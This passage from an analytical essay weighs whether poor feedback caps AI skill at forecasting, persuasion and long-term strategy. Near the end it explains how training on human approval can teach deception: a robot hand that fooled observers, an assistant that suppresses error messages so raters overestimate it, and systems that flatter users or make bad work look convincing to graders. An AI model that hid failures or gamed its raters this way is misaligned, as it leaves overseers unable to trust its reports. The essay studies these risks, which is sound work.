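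These studies are a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor than they seem. A statistical formula is a simple automated tool, and a team that averages its members' judgements removes much of their inconsistency. Goldberg's psychologists were well below the limit, but a team of them using his best formula might not have been. That formula accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the diagnoses (0.46² is 0.21). The rest may have come from chance, or from patterns in the test scores that the formula could not represent.

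Forecasters have the same problem. Daniel Reeves and colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on sports results and box-office takings. One explanation is that the models were already close to the limit of how well these events can be predicted.

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so their results are unusually hard to predict. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters' Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened) was 0.13 points better than the score from guessing 50 per cent every time. The equivalent improvement in the sports data was 0.04. Reeves and his colleagues had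 found that uneven matches did not give markets more of an advantage, but Alexander still thinks the Metaculus figures show that geopolitics is easier to predict.

Alexander then makes rough guesses about the limit, using a scale on which professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improves on people by as much as earlier advances in forecasting improved on what came before, it might reach 56 or 65. If people are as far from perfect forecasting as they turned out to be from perfect chess, it might reach 85. If a market gave an event a 50 per cent chance and the event then happened, systems with these three scores would, on average, have given it 54, 56 and 62 per cent.

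The guesses rest on analogies and what Alexander calls "napkin math", so they do not establish where the limit is. The two sides could agree on the numbers and still disagree about the conclusion, because Alexander would find even four points exciting, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor might not call that a meaningful advantage.

### Why has nobody become irresistible?

Another argument for a ceiling on persuasion is the lack of good evidence that anyone has ever learned to talk almost any stranger into almost anything. Salespeople, preachers, politicians and swindlers have practised persuasion for thousands of years, and the best of them have gained money and power by it. If anyone could learn to persuade people this reliably, some people should have done so repeatedly, with different audiences.

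Famous successes are weak evidence that people can learn skills from poor feedback, because so many people try that some will succeed by luck. If 1,000 politicians each had an even chance of winning each of ten campaigns, about one would win all ten by luck alone. A skill should also carry over to new circumstances. Steve Jobs did far better at Apple than at NeXT, and sceptics argue that even great leaders owe much of their success to a good match between their talents and the situation.

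Critics reply that manipulation and charisma have had enormous effects on history, and that machines may not share people's limits. All human persuaders have similar brains and can hold only one conversation at a time. In chess, for example, today's programs play better than any grandmaster ever has, and according to Alexander they can beat top players even after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns.

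The chess comparison shows that the best human can be far from the limit, but it doesn't show that this is true of persuasion, since a chess program can play millions of games against itself and see who won each one. The argument from history is weak too, because persuaders' poor feedback would probably leave them short of the limit wherever it is.

An adult is much cleverer than a small child but may still fail to talk the child into giving up a toy, which suggests that intelligence soon stops helping with persuasion. But adults are much better at this than other children are, because they can distract the child or offer something more attractive. Intelligence may therefore help a good deal with persuasion without ever making it reliable.

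### Chaos and long-term plans

Skill at long-term strategy may be limited for a different reason. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time, so that some weeks ahead even the best model predicts no better than the seasonal average. Economies and wars may become unpredictable in a similar way, because they involve large numbers of people reacting to one another. If so, extra intelligence would help most with medium-term planning. Far enough ahead, a simple rule of thumb would work as well as any other method, so an AI would have no advantage over a person using that rule.

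On this view, a company would gain much more from AI engineers than from an AI chief executive, because engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, while a board cannot test a ten-year strategy without carrying it out. For safety, the comparison that matters is between an AI that makes its own long-term plans and people who use AI systems for short, well-defined tasks, rather than the usual one between an AI and a human. If long-term planning adds little, people with such help could compete with that AI.

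Critics object that the mathematics of chaos applies to systems that stay within bounds, as the weather does. In many such systems, the range of likely states settles into the same pattern whatever the starting point, so knowledge of the present eventually becomes useless for predicting the future. Wealth and technology have instead grown for a long time and are probably still far from any physical limit, so a planner that accumulates them could build a lasting lead.

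Defenders answer that a simple trend line captures the predictable part of growth about as well as anything can, and that the chaotic part is noise over the long run. They add that complicated strategies are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so a cleverer planner gains little. Critics reply that slow and fast processes in the world affect each other, so a planner can start with the slow ones, which are easier to predict, and work back to what it should do now.

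The defenders' answer works better for forecasting than for planning. A trend line may predict the size of an economy, but a company can't use it to work out how to win a larger share. A planner can also adjust as events unfold, so it doesn't need to have predicted them years before. If two companies start out the same size and one makes slightly better decisions each year, so that it grows by 12 per cent a year while its rival grows by 10 per cent, it will be 43 per cent larger than its rival after 20 years.

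Defenders could accept this and say that people with AI advisers would make those better decisions too. The question is then whether a person with an AI does better than the AI alone, or at least no worse. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs beat programs alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person in such a team can now hardly do better than defer to the program. They think most work is different because it depends less on speed.

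People also have to tell their AI assistants what to do. If the task is "Stop anyone from breaking into our network", someone has to specify what counts as a break-in. Similarly, a mathematical proof that a program is secure guarantees security only if its assumptions about the hardware are correct. An AI planner might exploit a gap that people hadn't thought of. The planner wouldn't necessarily win, since the defenders would keep finding and fixing gaps, but the supply of good short-term help is less certain than the argument requires.

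### The test scores of chief executives

The main evidence that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions comes from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, which compared the Swedish army entrance test scores of men in elite occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers did better on the cognitive test than chief executives and politicians, who make longer-term decisions and are often better paid. The argument is that if quick and accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, and they do not.

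The trouble is that companies select their leaders for many qualities at once. Suppose success depends equally on four unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charisma, stamina and judgement of character. Measure each in standard deviations from the average, and let

overall talent = (intelligence + charisma + stamina + judgement) ÷ 2

Dividing by 2 gives overall talent a standard deviation of 1 as well. People three standard deviations above average in overall talent then average only 1.5 in intelligence, which is about the top 7 per cent. Intelligence matters as much as any other trait here, but most of the best leaders would not be exceptionally intelligent, because so few people are exceptional in all four traits. An AI with the same charisma, stamina and judgement as one of these leaders, but with intelligence six standard deviations higher, would have an overall talent of 6 instead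 of 3.

This example assumes that the benefits of intelligence continue at the same rate far beyond the human range. The Swedish scores come only from people, so they cannot confirm or refute this assumption.

Defenders also argue that, given how much companies pay their chief executives, boards would already have hired cleverer ones if they produced much better results. But boards, like personnel managers, never see how the applicants they rejected would have done, and they struggle to judge the leaders they did hire. Observers still disagree about whether Jack Welch, who ran General Electric for two decades, was a success. If boards learn so little from experience, their hiring choices are poor evidence about what makes a good leader.

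### Whether language models can learn from messy experience

Some sceptics think language models in particular are badly suited to wicked environments. In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) compare these models to the human memory that lets a pianist play a practised piece without thinking. They argue that such memory works for stable, repetitive tasks but gives a model "no way to successfully navigate" wicked environments.

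Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for suggestions, looks at them and leaves. The customer may have disliked them, been distracted or wanted time to think. A model doesn't remember past conversations unless someone puts a record of them in its prompt, and its internal settings don't change while it works. Developers could retrain it on each new set of conversations, but Wheeler and Jeunen say this is expensive and can make the model worse at what it had already learned.

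Wheeler and Jeunen offer an argument and a design, but no experiment. They propose attaching a separate learning system that tries different approaches, tracks the results and passes what it learns to the language model. If that works, the limit applies to a language model on its own, not to AI in general. A human shop assistant could not tell why one customer left either, but a company with millions of such visits could vary the suggestions at random and see which ones led to sales.

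Parts of Wheeler and Jeunen's case also look too pessimistic about the models. They say that language models fall short of true reasoning even on simple inferences, such as working out that whales breathe air because they are mammals. But Wang and colleagues' model learned to solve logic puzzles that require much longer chains of inference.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about learning, which is that AI improves slowly where gaining experience is slow or dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. They expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people or institutions, as it would with new medicines or economic policies.

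They also describe how a system can learn the wrong lesson from plentiful data. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

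A mathematical argument about long tasks also suggests that poor feedback limits what AI can learn. If each step of a plan has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step plan succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so a learner rewarded only for success would almost never receive a reward. But these odds assume that the learner never improves. If it first practises on short plans and cuts the risk at each step to 1 per cent, the 100-step plan succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. This practice helps only if short plans teach the skills that long ones need and the failures along the way are tolerable.

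### What would count against a ceiling

Narayanan still held this view in a 2026 keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* He compared "a surprising number of tasks" to weather prediction and said that people were already close to the limits. He did not return to the predictions about elections and persuasion. He put more weight on the difference between tasks whose results a computer can check and tasks such as creative work, for which nobody has a clear test.

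Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise expect AI to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Their prediction depends on feedback for open-ended tasks staying poor, so better ways of judging that work could overturn it.

The different claims need different tests:

| Claim | What would count against it | What would not |
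|---|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting | A system clearly beats the best teams, with their usual tools, on a large set of new questions, without seeing their forecasts or market prices | A tie with the best teams, or a win over amateurs |
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | People accept a serious cost to themselves more often after talking to an AI than after talking to skilled human persuaders | Changed opinions or small gifts to charity |
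| Extra intelligence adds little to long-term strategy | Organisations run by AI repeatedly outperform those run by people with the same AI engineers and advisers, and the gap widens over the years | AI doing better at separate tasks, such as programming |
| Language models cannot learn in wicked environments | A language model improves at a task with late or ambiguous feedback, and stays good at it when conditions change | Progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof |

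The forecasting prediction is the easiest to test, and AI has already come close to refuting it. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes results that fit a tie with people who have outstanding forecasting records better than they fit a win over them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the top systems may simply be repeating market prices. When researchers showed such prices to an earlier model, GPT-4.5, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.)

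A small advantage would also take a long time to confirm. Suppose a market is evenly split on each of a series of yes-or-no questions, and an AI picks the right side 54 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as for the two medical treatments, we would need about 1,200 independent questions for an 80 per cent chance of telling this from luck. If the AI were right 62 per cent of the time, we would need about 140.

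Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much their predictions should allow for minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters' poorly calibrated confidence and persuaders' limited patience. If an AI outperformed people only because it never got tired, they might say it had not really exceeded human ability. For safety, this allowance should be small, because an AI no more eloquent than a good salesperson could still do great harm if it talked to millions of people for as long as each would listen.

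## The case that AI can get round poor feedback

There are two ways an AI system might become skilled at a task where feedback is poor. It could learn the skill on other tasks, where feedback is quick and accurate, and then apply it to this one, which researchers call transfer. Or its developers could produce better feedback for the task itself, for example by running experiments or building a simulation. Neither would help with outcomes that depend on pure chance, so both address only the sceptics' second claim, that AI cannot get the feedback it needs.

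### Practising on one task to get better at another

People often succeed at projects they have never practised in full. The engineers who sent astronauts to the Moon had no earlier Moon programme to learn from, but they had learned physics, engineering and management on smaller problems, and they tested the parts before flying the whole mission. Repeating a long project many times to find out what works would be far too slow, so people mostly rely on reasoning and on trials that take days or weeks. If AI can do the same, training on mathematics, programming and short projects could make it a good long-term planner even if it never saw how a five-year plan turned out.

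Optimists also think an AI that could handle tasks lasting anywhere from a second to a month would be close to handling two-year tasks. The longest of those tasks would already be about 2.6 million times longer than the shortest, and a two-year task is only 24 times longer than a one-month task.

A longer task is often a different task, however. Making money in 100 minutes means trading, while making money over ten years usually means building a business, and skill at trading is little evidence of skill at building a business. Optimists reply that a project of several months already requires most of what a longer one does, such as preparing for setbacks and gaining resources that will be useful later. If so, the hard step is from minutes to months, and developers can collect at least some feedback on projects lasting months.

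A related argument is that high-level strategy may take less special ability than it seems to. The commentators and forecasters whom people trust most tend to work from public information and stand out by analysing it carefully, which AI might copy. Most executives reportedly spend less than a fifth of their time on strategy, so the people AI would compete with may not have had much practice. Programming also provides some evidence that AI can get round poor feedback, since models have improved at things that unit tests don't measure, such as organising a program sensibly. But badly organised code soon causes trouble for the people who work on it, so developers get much better feedback about this than they would about a foreign policy.

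Transfer is more plausible if rewards mostly bring out skills that a model picked up while learning to predict text, as Lv and colleagues suspected. Habits such as checking an answer or abandoning a failing approach are as useful in a business plan as in a proof. But a planner can't learn from these habits how a particular rival will react, and a planner who has never dealt with rivals may not know what to check.

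### Five ways of making better feedback

Each of the main methods repairs some faults in feedback and leaves others.

| Method | Faults it repairs | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling records of millions of interactions | Noise, scarcity | Delay, and any bias that the records share |
| Randomised tests | Bias in who receives which treatment | Delay, bias in the measure of success, and noise if the test is small |
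| Practice in simulation or against other AIs | Delay, scarcity, noise | Bias wherever the simulation differs from reality |
| Replaying the past with the outcome hidden | Delay | Noise, a limited stock of cases, and no record of the options that people rejected |
| A reward model that stands in for the outcome | Delay, scarcity, some noise | The biases of the people it learned from, and new errors that a system can exploit |

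AI's simplest advantage over people is that it can pool experience. A doctor who has treated thousands of patients can pass on only a little of that experience, but a developer can train one model on the records of every copy in use. Pooling doesn't help if all the records are misleading in the same way, like those of Zhang's negotiator, who made concessions only to people in a hurry.

A randomised test would show whether the concessions helped. If a coin toss decides whether the negotiator concedes or holds firm, each group will have about the same number of hurried opponents, and the difference in deals closed shows the average effect of conceding. Small effects require large tests. If a change to a shop's chatbot raises the share of visitors who buy something from 2 to 2.2 per cent, the earlier formula gives about 81,000 visitors for each version. A big online retailer could get that many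 in a day, but it would still need a year to learn which version kept more customers for a year. Counting first-week purchases instead would shorten the wait, but it would introduce bias if the sales pitch that sold more at first annoyed people later. Some decisions, such as whether a government goes to war, can't be randomised at all.

Simulation removes the wait and lets a learner return to the same point and try something else. It worked for AlphaZero because the rules of chess are the whole of chess. In a podcast episode, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its picture of the world through experience. Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and Javed call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". (They have founded a company that is trying to build systems that learn continually.)

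They are right about the mismatch, but a flawed simulator can still be useful. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 negotiating strategies in a simulator that misjudges each one's success rate by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the strategies are really all equally good, the top scorer will look about 16 points better than average, entirely because of error. If their real success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer will look about 23 points better than average and really be about 11 points better. In that case the AI finds a better strategy but badly overestimates it, so its developers would need to test the top strategies on real people before relying on their estimated success rates. The results would be worse if the errors were systematic, for example if every simulated opponent gave in to flattery.

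Replaying the past works by showing a system only what people knew at the time, asking it for a prediction or a plan, and then revealing what happened. Researchers have trained forecasting systems this way on questions whose answers are already known. For plans, 10,000 historical examples that each lasted a year seems an achievable number, but they contain less information than it suggests. If the companies all lived through the same recession, so that any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, then for estimating how often such plans succeed they are worth only

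10,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.05) ≈ 20

independent plans. Comparing plans from the same year removes the luck they shared, but only if the recession hit each kind of plan equally hard. The system may also have read about the outcome already, in which case it is remembering and not predicting.

A reward model gives an instant score where the real outcome would take years, as when researchers train a model to predict which papers will be widely cited. A milder version of this approach trains a system to predict its own later judgement. At each stage of a project, training moves the system's estimate of success towards the estimate it makes one stage later, and the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many projects, late failures then come to influence early decisions. But some projects still have to finish, and if the mid-project estimates are too optimistic, training makes the early estimates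 too optimistic as well.

Developers can combine these methods. They need quick feedback for training, because a system makes so many attempts, but they can use a much slower and more accurate check to evaluate the trained system. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, an occasional perfect check prevented some of the damage from a faulty one, which suggests that a little accurate feedback can also help during training. It is unknown how much accurate feedback a system would need to learn to produce a war plan or a five-year business strategy.

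### The price of practising on people

Good practice at persuasion may be hard to find. Language models learn about people from human writing and from rewards based on human preferences. According to an argument posted on a forum in August 2026, this could teach a model to predict what people believe and do without teaching it what happens when it tries to influence them. To provide that practice, a developer would have to have the model practise on other AIs, which may not respond as people do, or hire a great many people. Good data would be very expensive, so even advanced systems might still have poor social skills.

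The cost depends heavily on what the developer wants to measure. If a 20-minute conversation costs £5, comparing two tactics that succeed 55 and 50 per cent of the time takes 3,120 conversations and about £16,000. Training on 57,000 exercises, as many as Lv and colleagues had maths problems, with 16 attempts at each, would take 912,000 conversations and about £4.6 million. A large AI company could easily afford that. It would cost more to find out whether people still held the new opinion a year later, or would make serious sacrifices to act on it. Paid volunteers also know they are in an experiment, and may be easier or harder to persuade than a suspicious official.

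Companies can also get feedback on persuasion from their users' ordinary conversations. Some people tell a chatbot that they hold a view but are open to changing their mind, and a few later write that it has convinced them. A company could compare models by how often this happens. But these users are a poor sample because they were already open to persuasion, and many others change their minds or stop listening without saying so.

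Under the forum argument, AI could still get round poor feedback in two ways. It might gain social skill as a by-product of general intelligence, or it might persuade people through its command of facts, without much social skill. Experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders partly support the second, since much of the AI's advantage seems to come from producing more information faster.

### Research that only argument can check

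Feedback is easier to get for some kinds of research than for others. Writers on AI safety distinguish work that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof from work that they can check only by thinking and arguing about it. This distinction depends on how the work can be checked, whatever kind of thought produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions and verify its mathematics. Much of philosophy cannot be checked in these ways, nor can most speculation about the distant future or some of the research on how to keep very capable AI under control.

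People have a much better record on the first kind. A geologist who doubted that continents move could dismiss one line of evidence, but supporters could keep gathering others until the doubters conceded. Philosophers have no equivalent way to settle their disagreements, some of which have lasted for centuries. An AI that learned from philosophers' approval would learn from judges who often can't agree on what a good answer looks like.

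One proposal is to predict how a system will do on hard problems from how it does on easier ones. Developers could train it on problems of difficulty one, test it at difficulty two, and treat the results as evidence about difficulty three, where nobody can check the answers. But the system may have learned to give answers that look right to whoever grades them. At the first two levels, those answers would mostly be correct, so the test would not reveal the problem.

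Omissions are particularly hard to catch. If a scientist asks an AI whether a paper has missed anything important, the scientist can check any gap it points out, but has nothing specific to check if it says the paper is complete. A system that flatters its users will give that answer too often. Developers can plant errors in papers and reward a system for finding them, but planted errors may be unlike the ones that nobody has noticed.

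By this standard, persuasion is closer to experimental science than to philosophy, since a researcher can observe whether people changed their minds. Long-term strategy falls in between. Its outcome can eventually be observed, but may come too late, and people may disagree about whether the strategy caused it.

### What training on mathematics does for other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not carried the gains over to other subjects. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The version trained by RL also did well in other subjects, but the version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

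This supports transfer, at least for RL, but only over a modest distance. The other subjects included science questions, programming and following instructions, where a computer can mostly mark the answers, so a model that moves from algebra to chemistry questions is still in a kind learning environment.

Other researchers replace the automatic check with written grading criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave each question its own checklist, which for a medical question might include the warnings a good answer should give, and had a language model score the answers against it. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models trained this way did up to about 30 per cent better than models trained on a single overall rating. HealthBench also marks answers against written criteria, so the experiment shows that training on checklists can teach a model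 to satisfy similar checklists. It doesn't show whether patients would be better off, which depends on how much the doctors who wrote the criteria left out.

Systems can also improve at open-ended discussion without any change to their weights. In one experiment, agents built on Qwen3:30b and o4-mini debated set topics, reflected on where their arguments had been weak and edited the notes they carried into later debates. In paired comparisons, judges preferred their answers to those of agents without this process. This shows that the agents became better at winning comparisons, but on policy questions the preferred answer may not be the right one.

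The general record of AI progress also doesn't settle whether AI can get round poor feedback. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warned that these measures lean towards programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

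### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

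The usual calculation assumes that

ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = β × ln(h ÷ t)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put 80 per cent horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50 per cent ones. That makes β about 0.86, so each fivefold cut in length multiplies the odds of success by four.

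The same paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, they reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

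METR also included tasks that are hard to score, and models are improving on these too, though from a lower level. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Designing a good test requires some of the same judgement as choosing a good experiment, so the first result is fairly direct evidence that models' research taste has lagged behind their programming skill.

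Data from inside AI companies shows a similar unevenness, but it doesn't closely match the divide between checkable and uncheckable work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents were affecting the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the results. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Those coding tasks are difficult, but engineers can test whether the code works.

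The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures show that the famous charts are wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with METR horizons estimated from a broader index of benchmark scores. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His figures imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

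Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible or hopelessly vague, a model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. By METR's formula, its 80 per cent horizon would then be a fifth of what it would be on sound requests. If the share were 19 per cent, the horizon would shrink about 32-fold, close to the gap that Naam found for OpenAI, with no difference in the model's ability. Real requests may also be harder because they are messier. Either way, a 12-minute limit is a poor description of a system that completes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks.

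### Freelance work as a test

The strongest sign of progress on tasks without automatic checks comes from Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index*. AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

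A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months is very hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answer. But a freelance project has a written brief and a finished product that the client can look at the same day, so the feedback, though a matter of judgement, isn't especially late or misleading. The index is therefore better evidence about design work or report writing than about a military campaign, and we can't tell from it whether the skill came from mathematics and code or from practice on similar projects.

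### Why this progress is hard to measure

Even for checkable tasks, the exact numbers are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take people. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee thought the chart might soon be obsolete (*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

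The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

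Equal proportional increases in task length may not require equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as task length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

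When work is hard to score, the results also depend on who or what scores it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an algorithm scores it. A program may pass its tests even though no colleague would accept it. But human judgement is slow and expensive, and people make mistakes that can hide progress or make it appear where there is none.

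Suppose graders accept 15 per cent of bad work and reject 15 per cent of good work. If the share of a model's work that is good doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, its score, meaning the share of its work that graders accept, rises from 29 to 43 per cent. If the model gets no better but learns to make bad work look convincing, so that graders accept 30 per cent of it, its score rises to 41 per cent. With a few hundred projects, nobody could tell these two models apart by their scores. Training on human approval makes a model more likely to learn to make bad work convincing, and testing with similar graders makes this harder to notice.

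### Telling transfer from familiarity

A model may do well at an uncheckable task because it learned general skills elsewhere, or because it practised on tasks very like the ones in the test. To separate these explanations, researchers could take two copies of a model and give one extra RL on mathematics and code alone. They would then give both copies problems that arose after the training data ended, such as planning a response to a new regulation. Judges could score the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, using criteria that played no part in training. Where possible, the researchers would also compare the answers with what later happened.

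If general skill transfers, the copy with the extra training should do better, and it should keep some of its advantage as the tasks become less like mathematics. If it is instead relying on familiar material, its advantage should shrink when researchers change the setting but keep the underlying problem. Even in mathematics, the tests need new problems, because some Qwen models could complete half of the MATH-500 problems from memory.

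Outside researchers can do this with open models, but the strongest systems belong to companies that seldom publish a full list of the tasks they train on. Outsiders can't tell from Fable 5.2's score on the *Remote Labor Index* whether Anthropic trained it on thousands of mock freelance projects or on none.

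## Deception: the case that flawed feedback teaches it

A student whose teacher cannot tell a sound essay from a fluent one learns little about sound argument from the marks, but soon learns what the teacher likes. An AI system that learns from human approval is in the same position. Each answer gets a score within moments, and the score accurately records whether the judge approved, so the system has a kind learning environment for winning approval, even though it may be a wicked one for learning to do the task well.

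### Judges who can be fooled

An early case came from the first work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a system's attempts, and their choices train a reward model that RL then uses. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI used it to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so people watching the video thought it had a grip. Some of its attempts had happened to look right, people approved of them, and training made them more common, even though the program had no concept of an audience.

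Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, turned this into a general warning in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Trial and error makes systems good at whatever we can measure. We can easily measure whether a system has persuaded someone, but not whether it has helped them find out what is true.

Holden Karnofsky takes the argument further in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes. Judges are sometimes confused or misinformed, and a system then gets more reward for the answer they expect than for the true one. Suppose the developers notice some of the false answers, train against them, and then find fewer. The system may have become more honest, but it may instead have become better at deceiving them, or learned to deceive only when they are unlikely to notice. Karnofsky compares this to professional cycling, where testers caught many of Lance Armstrong's rivals while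 he looked unusually clean because he was better at hiding his drug use.

Training pushes a system towards deception more strongly when it is easier to make answers look right than to make them right. Suppose a system is right half the time, and judges approve 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60 per cent. If it learns to make its wrong answers convincing enough that judges approve 65 per cent of them, its overall approval rises to 72.5 per cent. To gain as much by being right more often, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50 to about 81 per cent. It might manage that on an easy task, but where the feedback is too poor to teach accuracy, it may only be able to improve how its answers look.

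### The missing error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when a rater sees only part of what a system did. In the paper's example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then a second program that needs the driver, and the rater reads a log. The assistant can stop after installing the driver, attempt the second installation with any errors shown in the log, or attempt it with a command that suppresses error messages.

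The driver is worth 1 point, a successful second installation is worth 10, and a failed one costs 5. Hiding a failure costs a further r points, because the rater objects to it. If the log shows only that the driver works, then either the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of 1 − 5 − r. A rater who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is s will therefore value this log at

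1 − s(5 + r)

A visible failure leaves a total of −4. Hiding failures earns a better score than showing them whenever the first number is higher than the second, which is when

s < 5 ÷ (5 + r)

Suppose r is 5, the second installation works half the time, and the rater's suspicion is 20 per cent.

| What the assistant does | Average score from the rater | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | −1 | 1 |
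| Attempts the second installation and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts the second installation and hides any error | 5 | 1 |

Training on the rater's scores favours hiding errors, even though showing them is much more valuable. With these numbers, the assistant would learn to show errors only if the rater's suspicion were above 50 per cent.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the second installation works only 10 per cent of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But a rater whose suspicion is 60 per cent values the short log at −5, while an open attempt averages −2.5. The assistant then learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because this shows the rater that it is hiding nothing.

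Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two things must happen whenever training on partial observations goes wrong in this way. For any behaviour,

average score − true average value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If training picks a behaviour that scores higher than the best one but is worth less, the left side of the equation has grown. So the rater must be overestimating the system more, underestimating it less, or both. They call the first "deceptive inflation". The second is "overjustification", in which the system gives up real value to make a good impression. (The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.)

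The theorem depends on the rater having mistaken beliefs. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would give the right scores on average, even without seeing the errors. Real raters might get closer to this if they later found out what the short logs had hidden. They usually don't, so they too are in a wicked learning environment.

Developers could also measure the raters' beliefs and correct for them. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests, though in one of the three it did so by luck. In some situations, however, the raters' choices fit several sets of values equally well, and no number of further ratings would show which set was right.

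### Wrong answers that people approved

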